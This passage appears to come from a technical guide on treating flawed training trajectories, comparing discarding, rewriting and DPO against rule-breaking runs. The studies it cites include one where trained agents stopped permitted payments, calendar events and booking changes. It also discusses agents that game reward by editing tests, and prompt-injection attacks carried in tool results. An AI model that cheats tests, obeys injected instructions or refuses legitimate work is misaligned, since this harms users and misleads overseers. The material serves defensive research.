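Detectors often reject unusual work on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of its problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Such a checker would reject 49 of 100 sound solutions to the hardest problems. Discarding those 49 would leave 51 to learn from, but giving them a weight of −1 would cancel nearly all the training signal from the other 51, to the extent that the solutions use the same skills.

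In RL, which flaws the checker misses matters more than how many it misses. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards randomly reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards had no errors. In another experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a checker that accepted wrong numbers on only one side of the true answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it made fewer errors at the start.

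So the developer should read a sample of the actual batch and not rely on an error rate from a vendor or a benchmark alone. By reading 200 flagged trajectories, the developer can estimate the share of false alarms to within about 7 percentage points. Reading 1,000 unflagged ones would turn up about seven missed flaws in this example, which is enough to tell a rate of 0.67% from 3% but not from 1%.

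The sample should include two kinds of trajectory that detectors often get wrong:

- **Honest failures.** *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, finds that hidden tests sometimes flag legitimate solutions that simply don't generalize. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore tests monitors on this distinction, and sets a limit of 20% on false alarms among honest failures.
- **Failed cheats.** Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, measured how often a detector scores a flawed run above a sound run on the same problem, where guessing gives 50%. When agents could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful cheats scored 13% to 65% at recognizing attempts. Detectors trained on attempts scored 96% or more.

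### A direct test of discarding against rewriting

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, compared the two treatments on unsafe answers. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary tasks such as mathematics can make it less safe, so they mixed in 10% safety data that the model had generated itself. Some of its answers to dangerous requests were unsafe, and they excluded those answers in one version and revised them in another. The table shows the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning, averaged over five tasks with three runs each.

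| Safety data | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Unsafe answers left in | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Unsafe answers excluded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe answers revised | 0.58% | 0.50% |

For Llama, revision worked far better than exclusion, and accuracy on the fine-tuning tasks was similar. Fang and colleagues think exclusion did worse because it removes the difficult requests, much as rejection sampling loses hard problems. OLMo was already safe, so neither treatment could improve it much.

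The comparison isn't clean, however, because the revision arm was also trained on many more of the difficult requests. Unsafe answers made up less than 10% of the generated data, but the revised ones could make up as much as half of the safety data used in training. A fairer test would give both arms equally difficult requests. The two reported measures, harmful responses and task accuracy, also wouldn't show whether a model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

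### Policy-Verified Self-Training

Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, compares discarding with negative labeling, using the same checks on agent runs for both. The agent, Qwen3-8B, works in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which some tool results contain malicious instructions. Yu wrote a one-page security policy for each area, and a compiler from earlier work turned each policy into a fixed program, called a gate, that can block the agent's tool calls. For example, it blocks a payment unless the user named the recipient or the recipient already appears in the account history.

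Developers normally use a gate to block calls while an agent is running. Yu also used it to label training data:

1. The agent attempts each training task four times, with and without an attack, which gives 2,351 trajectories.
2. The gate checks every recorded call, and the benchmark records whether the agent completed the task.
3. SFT uses 158 trajectories that completed the task with no forbidden call.
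4. DPO continues from that model with 113 pairs. The chosen run is a clean success. The rejected run attempts the same task but breaks a rule, and Yu cuts it off just after the turn with the first forbidden call.

Yu also trained control models with different rejected runs but the same source of chosen runs and the same settings. The table shows results under attack on tasks held out from training, with the gate switched off.

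| Training | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 12.4% | 37.2% |
| SFT on all successes | 35.4% | 5.4% | 30.8% |
| SFT on clean successes | 40.2% | 5.5% | 28.8% |
| Then DPO against failures without violations | 41.0% | 6.5% | 31.9% |
| Then DPO against any failures | 45.1% | 1.2% | 20.2% |
| Then DPO against runs where the attack succeeded | 40.2% | 0.4% | 22.0% |
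| Then DPO against violations | 39.9% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

Discarding the successes that broke a rule reduced violations by only 2 points, because most successes hadn't broken any. DPO with rule-breaking runs as the rejected examples reduced violations by another 18.5 points. This improvement seems to have come from the content of the rejected runs, since DPO against failures without violations didn't help, and the two controls in which about half of the rejected runs broke a rule had results in between. The number of pairs doesn't explain the difference, since a model trained on 73 of the 113 pairs did just as well.

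Where the rejected run ends may also matter. When Yu cut the same runs at a random turn, the trained model broke a rule in 16.9% of test runs, compared with 9.2% for the matching model trained with the cut at the forbidden call. Yu trained each version only once, and the confidence interval for the difference just reaches zero.

The effect carried over to some new situations. With an attack format not used in training, violations fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. Training only on banking and travel tasks reduced violations on office tasks from 34.8% to 16.7%, close to the 14.1% for a model that had also trained on office tasks.

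But part of the improvement came from the agent avoiding useful actions. The completion rate on travel tasks fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. On those that required the agent to change something, it fell from 64.3% to zero because the agent had stopped creating calendar events. Gains on office tasks hid this in the overall average. In banking, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reduced its violations about as much, but its completion rate fell from 48.6% to 38.0% after training.

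In a more extreme case, on a separate airline benchmark, the agent changed no bookings in 60 simulations after DPO, so it broke no rules about changing them. It still completed 31.7% of the tasks, presumably because some required no change. Before DPO, it had completed 40.0%.

The gate's false alarms probably contributed to the avoidance. Of 570 successful training runs, 71 contained a call that the gate refused, but in 26 of those the call was what the user had asked for. One rule blocked payment to an account number printed in a bill that the user wanted paid. Discarding those runs left the SFT data with no legitimate payments, so the later pairs showed payments only as something to avoid. Yu recommends running the gate on the untrained model's attempts before training and checking whether it refuses any actions the user requested.

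The study leaves several things untested:

- It includes no rewritten runs and no RL penalty, so it can't rank all three treatments.
- It reports no tests of general ability outside agent tasks.
- Both models belong to the Qwen family, and many of the secondary results come from a single training run.
- The training and test tasks share the same injected goals, and Yu wrote some of the policies with those goals in mind.
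- The gate that chose the training data also measured the violations, so a gap in its rules would affect both. The benchmark's separate record of successful attacks is some protection against this.

Yu keeps the gate running after training. It had to intervene in 8.8% of runs, compared with 39.2% for the untrained model.

### A fair trial

A developer with enough data can compare the treatments directly. All the arms should start from the same model and the same batch:

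- **Untreated.** SFT on the whole batch, with the flawed trajectories left in.
- **Discarded.** Another sound attempt at the same prompt replaces each flagged trajectory.
- **Rewritten.** A checked rewrite replaces each flagged trajectory.
- **Rejected.** SFT as in the discarded arm, then DPO with the flagged trajectories as rejected responses.
- **DPO control.** The same, but neither response in any pair has the flaw.

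The developer should also test the original model without further training.

Each treatment needs to be tested with the same prompts and the same number of examples and training tokens. Otherwise one may win because it added data or shifted the set toward harder tasks. In a simple matched comparison, *ClawTrack* (2026) trained models with the same settings on either 5,000 successful trajectories chosen at random or 5,000 chosen for the quality of their steps. The trajectories chosen for step quality gave better results at all three model sizes.

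Matching can be difficult. In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), one environment had too few rejected examples for the unfiltered control, so 657 of the 2,086 examples came from the accepted set. According to the paper, this overlap makes filtering look less useful than it is. Token counts are also hard to match, because DPO trains on two responses per prompt and rewrites are often longer than the originals. The DPO control solves this for the rejected arm, and the developer can choose rewrites close to the original length.

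Requiring the same prompts in every arm has another drawback. Some hard problems have no other sound attempt, so the discard arm can't include them, and they must be dropped from every arm. But recovering such problems may be the main benefit of rewriting. To show which treatment makes better use of resources, a second comparison should let each treatment use everything it can recover from the batch within the same total compute budget. The matched trial shows only whether the treated text is better.

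The trial also needs several training seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe with different seeds and found about twice as much variance from training as from the choice of test questions. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, detecting a true difference $d$ between two arms 80% of the time takes about

$$n \approx 16\,(s/d)^2$$

seeds per arm. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that is 16 seeds for a 5-point difference and 100 for a 2-point difference. Outcomes that either happen or don't also need many seeds. Wong and colleagues saw hacking in four of ten runs with one treatment, and telling a 40% failure rate from a 10% one takes about 30 runs per arm. Most developers can't afford this at full scale, so they should run the trial on a smaller model and treat small differences as unresolved.

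The developer should choose the main measure before seeing the results. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) compared choosing trajectories by the agent's behavior with choosing them by outcome. Choosing by behavior gave the higher overall score, 30.66 against 26.13, but choosing by outcome improved eight of the 12 settings, against seven for behavior. A developer who picked the measure after seeing these results could justify either method.

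### What to measure

| Measure | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|
| The trait on tasks like the training data | The treatment didn't work, or the detector missed too many flaws |
| The trait on distant tasks | The model learned to behave well only in familiar situations |
| Success by difficulty | The treatment removed too many hard problems |
| Permitted uses of a restricted action, and harmless requests answered | The model avoids the flaw by doing less |
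| Length, common phrases and formatting | The model copied the rewriter's style |
| General ability, including instruction following | Training damaged unrelated skills |

A model's results on tasks similar to its training data can be very different from its results on unfamiliar tasks. In *Teaching Claude Why*, training on scenarios close to the tests improved results on those tests but not on a broader assessment of the model's behavior.

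To measure success by difficulty, the developer should group the problems by the original model's pass rate before training starts. If success on the hardest tenth falls by 20 points and nothing else changes, the overall average falls by only 2 points, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Yu's travel results are a reason to also report each type of task separately.

Training can weaken a detector, so the developer should also retest it on text from the trained model and have a person read a sample of the outputs. If RL follows, the developer should repeat all the measurements after it.
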